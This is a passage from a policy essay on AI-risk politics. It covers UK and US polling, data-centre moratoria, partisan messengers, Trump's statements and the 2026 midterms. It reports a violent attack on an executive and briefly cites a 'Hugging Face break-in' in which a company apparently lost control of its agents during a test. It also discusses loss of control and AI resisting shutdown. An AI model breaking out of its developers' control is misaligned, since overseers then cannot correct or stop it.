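The argument can extend to loss of control by adding the principle that owners should not be free to build a product they cannot control. Neighbours of a chemical plant don't need to be chemists to insist that it close if it keeps leaking gas, but they need evidence of leaks and some reason to think the gas is dangerous. For AI, a speaker has to show that companies can't reliably control their systems and that a failure could do catastrophic harm to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that one company lost control of its agents during a test, but the claim about catastrophe still depends on expert inference.

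Evidence that the owners of AI companies are greedy suggests that they would cut corners if AI were difficult to control, but not that it is difficult to control. The corporate-power story also shows the owners using AI to get what they want, whereas in a loss of control they fail, and the system harms them along with everyone else. A speaker who has portrayed the owners as highly capable schemers then has to explain why they would lose control of their own systems.

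### The UK Compass survey

The main polling evidence for the corporate-power argument comes from Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a report that also advises campaigners and politicians on what to say about AI. Diffusion ran the study with CPS Insights, in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropy co-founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults from its online panel between November 27 and December 19, 2025, and Diffusion held five focus groups in April 2026. Diffusion weighted the survey to match the adult population and reports a margin of error of 2.7 points for the whole sample.

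Respondents chose between two statements. One called for reining in "the unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" who use technologies like AI. The other called for supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists behind such innovations, because they help the economy and national security. Overall, 63.5% chose the first statement and 27.1% the second.

| People intending to vote | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Difference (points) |
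|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% | +84 |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | +31 |
| Reform | 55% | 34% | +21 |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | −2 |

Reform supporters made up roughly a quarter of the sample, so the margin of error for them is about 5 or 6 points. The true figure could be slightly under half, but they clearly preferred the first statement to the second. The report's website describes the same result as support for reining in "the US tech billionaires behind AI" and gives Labour's figure as 73%, so the report is the better source to quote.

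The wording favoured the first statement. Few people would defend "unchecked power", and the alternative contained no defence of billionaires. Respondents could also have chosen the first statement because they disliked the very rich, without any particular view of AI, and the survey had no version without AI for comparison. Preferring one of two statements doesn't show that respondents changed their minds or would act on the issue.

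Diffusion tested two versions of the first statement. In the "wealth" version, billionaires were using AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. In the "takeover" version, they were using it to control people's lives and the country. Diffusion sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The headline figure probably combines the two versions, because weighting both sets of results by group size gives about 63% or 64%. Diffusion concludes that the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but its chart shows that 91% of the group it calls Alarmed Populists chose the wealth version and 85% chose the takeover version. "Takeover" here refers to billionaires, so campaigners can't cite the result as evidence that people fear a takeover by machines.

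Diffusion may be overstating its case when it describes this as the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters. In a separate online dial test, a message about an independent regulator finished at 72 out of 100 both in the whole sample and among Disengaged Traditionalists, the group that Diffusion links most closely to Reform's rise. A message about paying artists and writers whose work trains AI scored 83 among Pragmatic Sceptics, many of whom were moving to the Greens, and 84 among Alarmed Populists. Diffusion reports these scores by attitude group, not party, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. The five dial-tested messages didn't include the billionaire statement, though the one about artists also accused American technology billionaires.

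The billionaire statement also did poorly with some people who already favoured regulation. "Hopeful Regulators", who want strong AI laws and trust the government more than other groups do, narrowly preferred the pro-business statement, by 52% to 44% over the wealth version of the billionaire statement and by 48% to 41% over the takeover version.

The study also tested a message about keeping AI under human control, which had the lowest scores while people listened, starting at 54 and ending at 66. When people rated it afterwards, Alarmed Populists gave it 77, close to the 79 they gave the independent regulator, so reflection helped. The focus groups were less receptive. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, had argued that the people behind AI wanted to make ordinary people dependent on it so that they could cut staff and make more money. When the conversation turned to loss of control,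 she called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers failing in the year 2000. Another participant thought you could just pull the plug. Kirstie was only one person, but she accepted the whole corporate-power argument and still dismissed the risk of losing control of AI.

### Opposition to data centres

People can attend the hearing about whether a company may build a data centre (a warehouse of computers that train and run AI) near their homes, but most can't attend the meeting where it decides to train a new model. Disputes over data centres are the clearest case in the United States of complaints about AI companies turning into political action.

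Opponents of new data centres are politically mixed. Schneier on Security describes progressives and Trump supporters campaigning together in states including Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan, mainly over environmental damage and electricity bills. That is an impression from one essay, but it fits the Annenberg survey, in which most Democrats and most Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. The campaigners' demands range from making companies pay for power grid upgrades to stopping construction altogether. The table shows what happened to some of the proposals in 2026.

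| Place | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Pause projects over 20 megawatts | Legislature approved it; governor vetoed it |
| Vermont | Protect residents from the financial and environmental effects of large AI data centres | Governor vetoed it on May 28; an override failed the next day |
| New York | Regulate large data centres and halt permits for a year | Legislature passed it on June 4 |
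| New York | Pause new projects over 50 megawatts by executive order | Governor signed the order on July 14 |
| A Maryland county | Two-year moratorium | County adopted it in July |
| Indianapolis | Pause new projects | A city commission rejected the idea; the council president then planned to propose it again |

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Its order stops the largest projects while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and the climate. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 14 state legislatures had considered restrictions by July, but that most of the restrictions in force came from towns and counties. Some New York legislators found the order too weak. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that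 in early December a stricter bill was on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

Politicians divided along party lines more than voters did. In Vermont, the Republican governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a bill to regulate data centers, and the vote to override him was 83 to 52, short of the 90 votes needed. James (2026), a Democratic legislator who supported the bill, says in *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto* that it had backing from all parties during the session, but that Republicans switched sides after the veto. Robinson (2026) reports in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* that one of Scott's own deputies urged Congress in September to pass the kind of rules he had rejected. In New York, a Democrat signed the order, and Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that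 advocates for AI feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere.

Still, opponents of data centres did much more than the participants in the petition experiment, few of whom signed anything. In April, organisers with the Black Church Coalition in Indianapolis warned councillors who seemed to be ignoring constituents' opposition to expect a fight at election time. By December, opposition to data centres was driving campaigns against sitting councillors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). The opponents had a specific building to oppose, a named official to blame and a vote they could influence.

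Keeping the subject local brings those advantages, but it also limits what the argument can achieve. A company that can't build in New York can build in another state. A pause on construction doesn't require anyone to test a model, and someone worried about electricity bills may be satisfied when the company agrees to pay for its own power. Widespread restrictions could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium until strong regulation is in place. So far, however, the measures that have passed mostly protect communities from the local effects of data centers.

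### Distrust of regulators and researchers

Safety rules need people who can tell whether an AI system is dangerous, and many of those people have worked for AI companies or taken their money. Nita, a civil servant in one of Diffusion's focus groups, complained that the bodies advising the British government on AI were full of current and former employees of the leading companies. The criticism may be fair, but a listener who accepts it could also dismiss the researchers who test models for danger. Merkley's experiment gives a reason to expect this, because populist rhetoric strengthened resistance to experts even when it didn't mention them.

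Many people also distrust regulators. In the UK, 80% of Diffusion's respondents did not trust the government to control AI, though 85% wanted stronger laws. The research group More in Common found that Reform supporters had less trust than other voters in every institution to introduce new technology, especially universities, the European Union and Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting and telecommunications. American conservatives in the Engagious dial tests accepted regulation only reluctantly. An audience can therefore agree that billionaires have too much power and still oppose giving power to a government agency.

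Independence seems to help. Diffusion measured how many people viewed various institutions favourably, minus how many viewed them unfavourably, and independent regulators scored +26. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, scored −8, though 54% had no opinion of it. Margaret, a retiree in one of the focus groups, thought the government couldn't regulate anything by itself but should bring in experts "and give them the power to act for us". She didn't object to expertise as long as the experts worked for the public. A speaker can lower the risk of spillover by criticising particular companies for particular decisions, and by explaining who would appoint and pay the testers.

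Populist anger may also lead to demands that go beyond safety rules. The blog *Artificial Debates* predicts that a politician will build a movement around "ban it", because that slogan is easier to communicate than careful regulation, and that the movement will dismiss anyone who defends AI as paid by the companies. There is no direct evidence for this prediction, but Diffusion warns of a similar danger among Alarmed Populists if protection never arrives. People who fear catastrophe might welcome a ban on building superintelligence. But a movement against AI in general could focus on chatbots and office software, and would probably lose the support of the Hopeful Regulators.

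### Hostility and violence

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate on fire. Police say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors brought state charges including attempted murder. Federal prosecutors allege that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to authorities cited by Local News Matters, he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

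The lawyer for the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman said his client had a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one of attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

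The suspect's alleged motive was fear of extinction more than resentment of corporate power. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes the federal complaint, which describes his writing about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Campaigners therefore can't assume that talking only about catastrophe is safer than attacking billionaires. If the authorities describe the document correctly, it combined a belief that everyone is about to die with a list of people to blame. A speaker who moves from corporate power to loss of control combines the same two ideas.

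Officials who decide on data centres have also faced hostility. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Getting arrested at a meeting isn't violence, and the threats come from a tiny share of the millions of people who oppose these projects.

No study has tested whether stories with corporate villains make violence more likely, and a single attack by a man who may have been mentally ill can't settle the question. Still, the precautions take little effort. A speaker can criticise what a company did without treating its employees as enemies, and can point to a hearing, a bill or a vote as the way to stop it. Condemning attacks also matters, because opponents will use them to discredit peaceful critics.

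### Remedies that don't make AI safer

People who object mainly to concentrated power may want remedies that do little for safety or reduce it. Examples include breaking up the largest companies and open release, in which a developer publishes a model so that anyone can run and modify it.

| Remedy | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Break up the largest companies | Reduces it | Unclear; more companies might race, but each would have less money and computing power |
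| Require open release | Reduces dependence on a few companies | Outsiders can inspect the model, but anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it |
| Tax AI profits | Shares some of the gains | Little |
| Require independent testing, with power to halt unsafe systems | Limits what owners may do, but may favour companies that can afford to comply | Reduces the risk if the tests detect the danger |

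In September, subscribers sued four AI companies, objecting to rivals agreeing to slow down together, as some of the companies' executives had proposed for safety reasons. An audience that sees the companies as a cartel will probably side with the subscribers.

Speakers can reduce the conflict by naming the remedy themselves. In Diffusion's survey, 78% preferred giving the government power to investigate, audit and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems, while 10% preferred trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily. In the dial test, approval rose by 11 to 18 points in every group as the speaker described a regulator that could test unsafe systems and switch them off. These British respondents seemed comfortable with strong testing powers when the speaker described them, although the dial test doesn't measure whether they would have preferred breaking up the companies.

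### The reply about China and delayed benefits

Defenders of the industry reply that restraint would give China the lead in AI and delay the technology's benefits. McGuire gives the strongest version of the China argument. He argues that in future wars the side with the better AI model will have a decisive advantage, and that Americans will not accept their military falling behind. He also expects AI to speed up scientific research and create whole industries, so a long pause would delay these benefits even if no rival took advantage of it.

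But McGuire rejects the conclusion that the United States should leave the companies alone. He thinks the government should test advanced models before release, and that keeping American chips and models out of Chinese hands would give it time to do so. He also warns that the longer Washington waits, the more likely it is to pass rushed rules after a crisis, which could be too weak to protect people and bad for competitiveness. If he is right, export controls ease the tradeoff between safety and keeping the American lead, though they wouldn't stop Chinese companies from building dangerous systems of their own.

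Even if the United States must race China, it doesn't follow that a few owners should decide how to race or keep the proceeds. This answer is weaker when the proposal is to stop development altogether, since a country that stops alone could fall behind. But the American dial tests suggested that this worry can lead people to support an international agreement.

The point about benefits is most persuasive when it concerns a particular person. Rory, who runs a children's mental-health service in Scotland, told Diffusion's focus group about an AI pilot that, if it works, will cut a suicidal teenager's wait for a first appointment from 18 weeks to 12. A campaign that sounded opposed to all AI would have no good answer to him. But Rory wanted a regulator with the power to switch systems off, and he described his pilot as an example of work in favour of regulation.

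## Who delivers the message

People who doubt scientists and executives may still believe a union official, a pastor or a politician who makes the same argument about jobs, corporate power or runaway AI agents. Trials on climate change and vaccination suggest that a well-chosen messenger can persuade some people whom experts don't, but that a politician who persuades one party can repel the other. By late 2025, populists on the American right and left were warning about AI. In September 2026, Donald Trump called such warnings a hoax.

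### Shared interest and party cues

A messenger can persuade by signalling a shared interest. A truck driver who hears that driverless trucks are ready for the road can't check the claim, but can ask what the speaker stands to gain. The manufacturer sells more trucks if people believe the claim. If the trucks spread, the driver loses a job and the head of the drivers' union loses members, so the driver has some reason to prefer the union's account. People outside the union could fairly suspect it of exaggerating.

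Americans doubt AI scientists' trustworthiness and values far more than their competence, so a union leader or a pastor who shares the audience's interests can supply the trust that the scientists lack. Shared interests are a reason to think a speaker is honest, but they don't make the speaker right. Neither a union leader nor a pastor knows whether an AI system would resist being switched off, so on that question they can only pass on someone else's judgement.

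When a party's leader takes a position, supporters learn what their side thinks, and many adopt it without looking at the arguments. Opponents may move the other way. So a party cue can divide the public, whereas people who share no interest with a union will mostly ignore what the union says. A position that people took from a leader may also last only until the leader changes it.

### Conservative voices on climate change

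Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues tested conservative messengers in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). For one month, they ran online videos aimed at conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts. BusinessLIVE (2021) describes two of the videos. In one, Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, talked about military bases threatened by rising seas. In the other, Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, said climate solutions don't necessarily lead to bigger government.

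According to Grist, an advertising software company used models to find conservatives with moderate views on climate change, and showed them the videos as often as possible in selected ZIP codes. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people in the districts before and after the campaign. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, and that the campaign convinced many of them that human activity causes it.

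This was a field trial, so people saw the videos in ordinary life rather than in a paid survey. But the trial can't show how much the messengers mattered, because the videos combined conservative speakers with arguments chosen for conservatives. No comparison group saw a professor make the general's point about military bases. The campaign also avoided the most hostile people because, Goldberg told Grist, persuasion works better on those in the political middle.

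The Journalist's Resource reports that the videos convinced some Democrats too, so a general and a former congressman apparently persuaded Republicans without alienating Democrats. Goldberg and colleagues caution that changing people's basic beliefs doesn't always change their behaviour or their support for policies.

### Trump's own words on vaccination

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested a much stronger party cue in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. In October 2021, Republicans made up 60% of unvaccinated American adults. Trump had recommended COVID-19 vaccines in interviews but had done little to publicise his recommendation since leaving office. The researchers turned his remarks on Fox News and a local Fox station into a 27-second advertisement. They spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 counties chosen at random from those with low vaccination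 rates. About 6 million people saw it.

The team had good reason to choose Trump. In a survey of unvaccinated Republicans that August and September, 40% had a great deal of confidence in his advice on the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community. He was also an unexpected messenger because people associated his party with doubts about the vaccine. A speaker who says the opposite of what an audience expects may get more attention and is harder to accuse of following the party line.

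Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 per county, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. If the advertisement had no effect, chance would have produced a rise at least this large about one time in ten. When the researchers gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer statistically significant even by their more lenient standard.

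The advertisement had the least effect where Trump was most popular. Larsen and colleagues split the counties at his median 2016 vote share, 69.4%, and the estimated effect was 259 vaccinations per county higher in the less pro-Trump half. If the halves were equal in size, the less pro-Trump counties gained roughly 230 vaccinations each and the more pro-Trump counties gained none. Trump's crowds had booed him that autumn for recommending the vaccine. Apparently a leader's cue can fail when it contradicts what the movement already believes, and social pressure in strongly conservative counties may have mattered more than a short video.

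Larsen and colleagues didn't test an advertisement without Trump, and they acknowledge that theirs may have worked simply because it was a good advertisement. An earlier survey experiment, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found mixed evidence that he was an especially effective messenger for conservatives.

### When an endorsement backfires

In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) studied how endorsements affect the public as a whole. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, they asked 14,946 Americans how likely they would be to take a safe and effective one. Some read that a particular person or organisation had endorsed it, and others did not.

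Trump's endorsement lowered the share of people likely to take the vaccine by 9 points. Strong Republicans became more willing, but Democrats became much less so. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading expert on infectious disease, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, Fauci's endorsement offset the drop that Trump's caused alone.

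The results changed within six months. By April 2021, Trump had turned strongly against Fauci. Among the 7,249 people in the April round who were still unvaccinated, Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 10 to 11 points, even among Democrats. This group was more reluctant than the earlier sample, so the change can't all be due to politics. Still, an expert who starts out non-partisan may not stay that way.

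The results of the two vaccine studies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies reached different audiences. YouTube placed Larsen and colleagues' advertisement on the Fox News channel more than on any other, while Baxter-King and colleagues surveyed a cross-section of the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a politician's endorsement raises support by 6 points among followers and lowers it by 12 among everyone else. If half the audience are followers, support falls by 3 points. If 80% are followers, it rises by 2.4 (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 12). The endorsement breaks even when two-thirds of the audience are followers. A partisan messenger may therefore be useful on their own podcast and harmful in a national advertisement, though podcast clips usually spread beyond the original audience.

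### Populists, unions and clergy on AI

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, is probably the best-known right-wing populist warning about AI. In late 2025 he called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*, which draws on an ABC News report. He said it could "crush the working class", and described federal support for AI infrastructure as "corporatism and crony capitalism". His arguments are about job loss and corporate power, though his language suggests something worse. Bannon remained a firm supporter of Trump, so his listeners can't easily dismiss him as an opponent.

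AlterNet also quotes Matt Walsh, a conservative podcaster, who called AI "probably the greatest crisis we face as a species right now". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected to the water and electricity that data centres use.

Senator Josh Hawley has turned similar complaints into bills. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. That November, he and another Democrat, Mark Warner, proposed that companies report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley presents himself as defending working people and families against technology companies, and his testing proposal would also cover loss of control over AI.

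Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, makes the job-loss argument to a different audience. His committee staff estimated in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, and he has called for a shorter working week and a tax on robots. The staff used ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk, which gives people who distrust AI companies a reason to question the figure. Sanders appeals to shared interest when he talks about work, but he has also appeared with Geoffrey Hinton to discuss the dangers of AI, so his case about survival still relies on an expert.

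The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, want state laws requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed both. Sean O'Brien, the union's president, spoke at the Republican convention in 2024, so he is not easily identified with either party.

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI and wants limits on automated surveillance and management. It is closer to the Democrats than the Teamsters are. Since 2023 it has also had a partnership with Microsoft meant to bring workers' views to AI developers, which a suspicious listener might see as useful access or as a conflict of interest.

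Religious leaders argue from human dignity. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to dignity, justice and labour. The same month, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, whom they had supported. They wanted America to lead in useful AI tools but not to build machines that were smarter than people and that nobody could control. Their letter shows that a messenger whom conservatives trust can raise loss of control without first talking about jobs.

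Researchers don't appear to have tested these messengers against one another on AI. Bannon and Sanders also have partly self-selected audiences, so their popularity doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind.

### A Senate vote and a joint statement

In the summer of 2025, right-wing and left-wing critics of the AI industry opposed the same measure in a federal budget bill. It would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years by making some broadband money conditional on their not doing so. Its opponents included Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, unions, many Republican governors and most Democrats. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

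The count overstates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the measure, voted to remove it once he had lost. Many senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on the copying of musicians' voices, and some objected on principle to overriding states. The vote shows that opposition to the AI industry could unite the parties, but not that 99 senators feared a catastrophe. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts how Trump later tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do.

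In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Bannon.

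The two conditions suit different audiences. Under the first, scientists would decide whether superintelligence was safe. Under the second, the public would decide whether anyone could build it. The second condition would give science-related populists who resent the first the power over research that they demand.

Under Alvin Goldman's test of independence, Bannon's signature adds little evidence that the danger is real, because he presumably learned about it from the same researchers. But it shows his audience that someone on their side heard the argument and took it seriously. The effect on the wider public is harder to predict. When Baxter-King and colleagues paired a politician with an expert, the expert offset the politician's harm, but the pair did no better than no endorsement. Either one would also probably have a smaller effect in a long list of names than they had alone in the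 study.

### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's position on AI had softened slightly before the row of September 2026. Dispatches reports that in March he accepted some rules on child safety and electricity prices, while still wanting to override state laws. On September 14, days after prominent warnings from insiders, he posted that AI fears were a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put these fears in the same category as the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He assured a technology conference in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

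This was nearly a pure party cue, because it was more about who was worried than about what AI might do. It also reversed the populist argument of critics such as Bannon, who cast the technology companies as the elite. Basu points out that the safety campaign gave Trump a familiar opponent, "an elite 'expert' class telling him no". Supporters who distrust experts could find a reason to follow either Bannon or Trump.

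Five days later, Trump promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force and asked his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, such as "Superior Intelligence". On October 4, he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026).

Trump's tone changed further in November. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). He no longer treated the danger as imaginary, but he had not accepted the rules that most people who fear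 it want.

### Whether Republicans followed

Some Republican politicians did not follow Trump. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government could catch up, and called for a one-year pause on new data centres in the state. Voters who looked to the party for guidance would have received conflicting cues.

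*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, immediately after the "hoax" posts. Safety was the top AI priority for 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats, while 18% of Republicans chose innovation. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. Asked whether Trump himself put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. So most Republicans either disagreed with Trump about AI or didn't yet know where he stood.

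Republican opposition to data centres is weaker than Democratic opposition but still large. In a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, published on September 15, 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). The Republican figure is lower than in the Annenberg survey that summer, but we can't infer anything about Trump's influence from the difference, because the surveys asked different questions of different groups.

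Trump's argument about China has more support among his voters than his claim of a hoax. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Someone speaking to this audience probably needs an answer to the argument about China more than further proof of danger.

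None of these polls measured Republican opinion with the same question before and after Trump's remarks, so they can't show whether it moved with him in September or back again in November. They do rule out a quick collapse in Republican concern. A slower change remains possible, because Republicans had become more confident in AI between 2024 and August 2026, while Trump was promoting it.

### AI in the midterm elections

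*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats, who won control of Congress on November 3, 2026. Opposition was clearest in local votes on the centres themselves, where the industry lost 40 of 41 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ballot measures have no party label, so a Republican could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. But places that hold such votes usually have organised opponents already, so the results don't measure national opinion.

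Texas Democrats made data centres part of their campaigns and won races the party had been losing for decades. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for the centres, which one research group expects to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, demanded a pause on construction. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an El Paso organiser said that rural counties especially understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. The organiser applied the corporate-power argument to a local budget and identified the politicians responsible.

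AI was not the main reason people voted as they did. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a report on exit polls, over half the voters called data centres a major factor. These results are compatible because a person can care about several issues and rank AI low among them. CBS News also reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, so their opposition was weaker than their party loyalty.

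Some Republicans who had distanced themselves from the industry lost anyway. Abbott had said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had sponsored a bill to make the centres pay for their utility use, lost to Sherrod Brown even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop Brown. The economy and Trump's unpopularity probably hurt these candidates more than any position on AI could have helped them.

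AI super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate, also spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

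Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Earlier, in a June Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and the opposing network, Public First, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI safety.

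These results are weak evidence that the industry's message failed, because most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. The pattern fits a bad year for Republicans better. Super PAC win rates are also a poor measure of influence, because the groups can spend small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway, as White shows with the crypto industry's super PACs.

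Public First's money is a problem for anyone campaigning against the power of AI companies, because an opponent can truthfully say that an AI company is paying for the message. Leading the Future has the same weakness, and in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Winning one side and losing the other

The public is still less divided over AI than over climate change. The climate figures in the table come from Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* and The Journalist's Resource, and are at least five years older than the AI figures.

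| Share who | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted global warming to be a high priority for the president and Congress | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Called addressing climate change a top concern (2021) | 49% | 10% | 39 |
| Put safety before innovation in AI (September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Oppose building data centres for AI (September 2026) | 75% | 47% | 28 |

The 7-point gap makes AI look less partisan than it is, because few people in any party will say that they don't put safety first. The data centre question is closer to a real political choice, and its gap is four times as large. Even so, a Republican who hears a warning about AI is much less likely to think their side has already rejected it than one who hears a warning about climate change.

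There is room for messengers from both parties, but the midterms may reduce it. Democrats have seen candidates who attacked data centres win in places the party usually loses, so more of them will probably do the same. If Democrats become the main people warning about AI, Republicans will have a partisan reason to doubt the warning. Trump was already giving them that reason in September. Bannon and Hawley make it less convincing as long as they keep speaking about AI, but their audiences may not be large enough to outweigh a president.

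Speakers with no party label avoid some of this risk. A trucker, a pastor or a retired general can tell people that someone like them is worried without telling them how to vote. Information can too. In Baxter-King and colleagues' later experiments, telling people what health officials recommended on masks raised support for the recommendation by 6 points in June 2021. In late 2022, facts about a coming wave of infections and the effectiveness of boosters raised willingness to get a booster by more than 8 points. Neither effect differed clearly by party. Some of the other messages they tested had little or no effect, but they did not widen the gap between the parties as Trump's endorsement had.

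## Whether concern about jobs and companies extends to catastrophic risk

Campaigners who fear catastrophe disagree about which danger to mention first. Some begin with jobs, children and data centres, and expect the laws people then demand to reduce catastrophic risk as well. Others talk about extinction from the start. Experiments suggest that people can worry about immediate harms and catastrophe at once, but nobody has shown that the first worry leads to the second. Most measures that would protect workers also wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping control.

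### The dispute over where to begin

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test put jobs first and existential risk last, make the fullest case for starting with everyday harms. They argue that when many groups complain about AI for different reasons, politicians come under pressure to act ("policy demand"), and the laws they pass can reach further than the complaint that prompted them. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one political cause. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a forecast, and warn that spillover to catastrophic risk is "not guaranteed".

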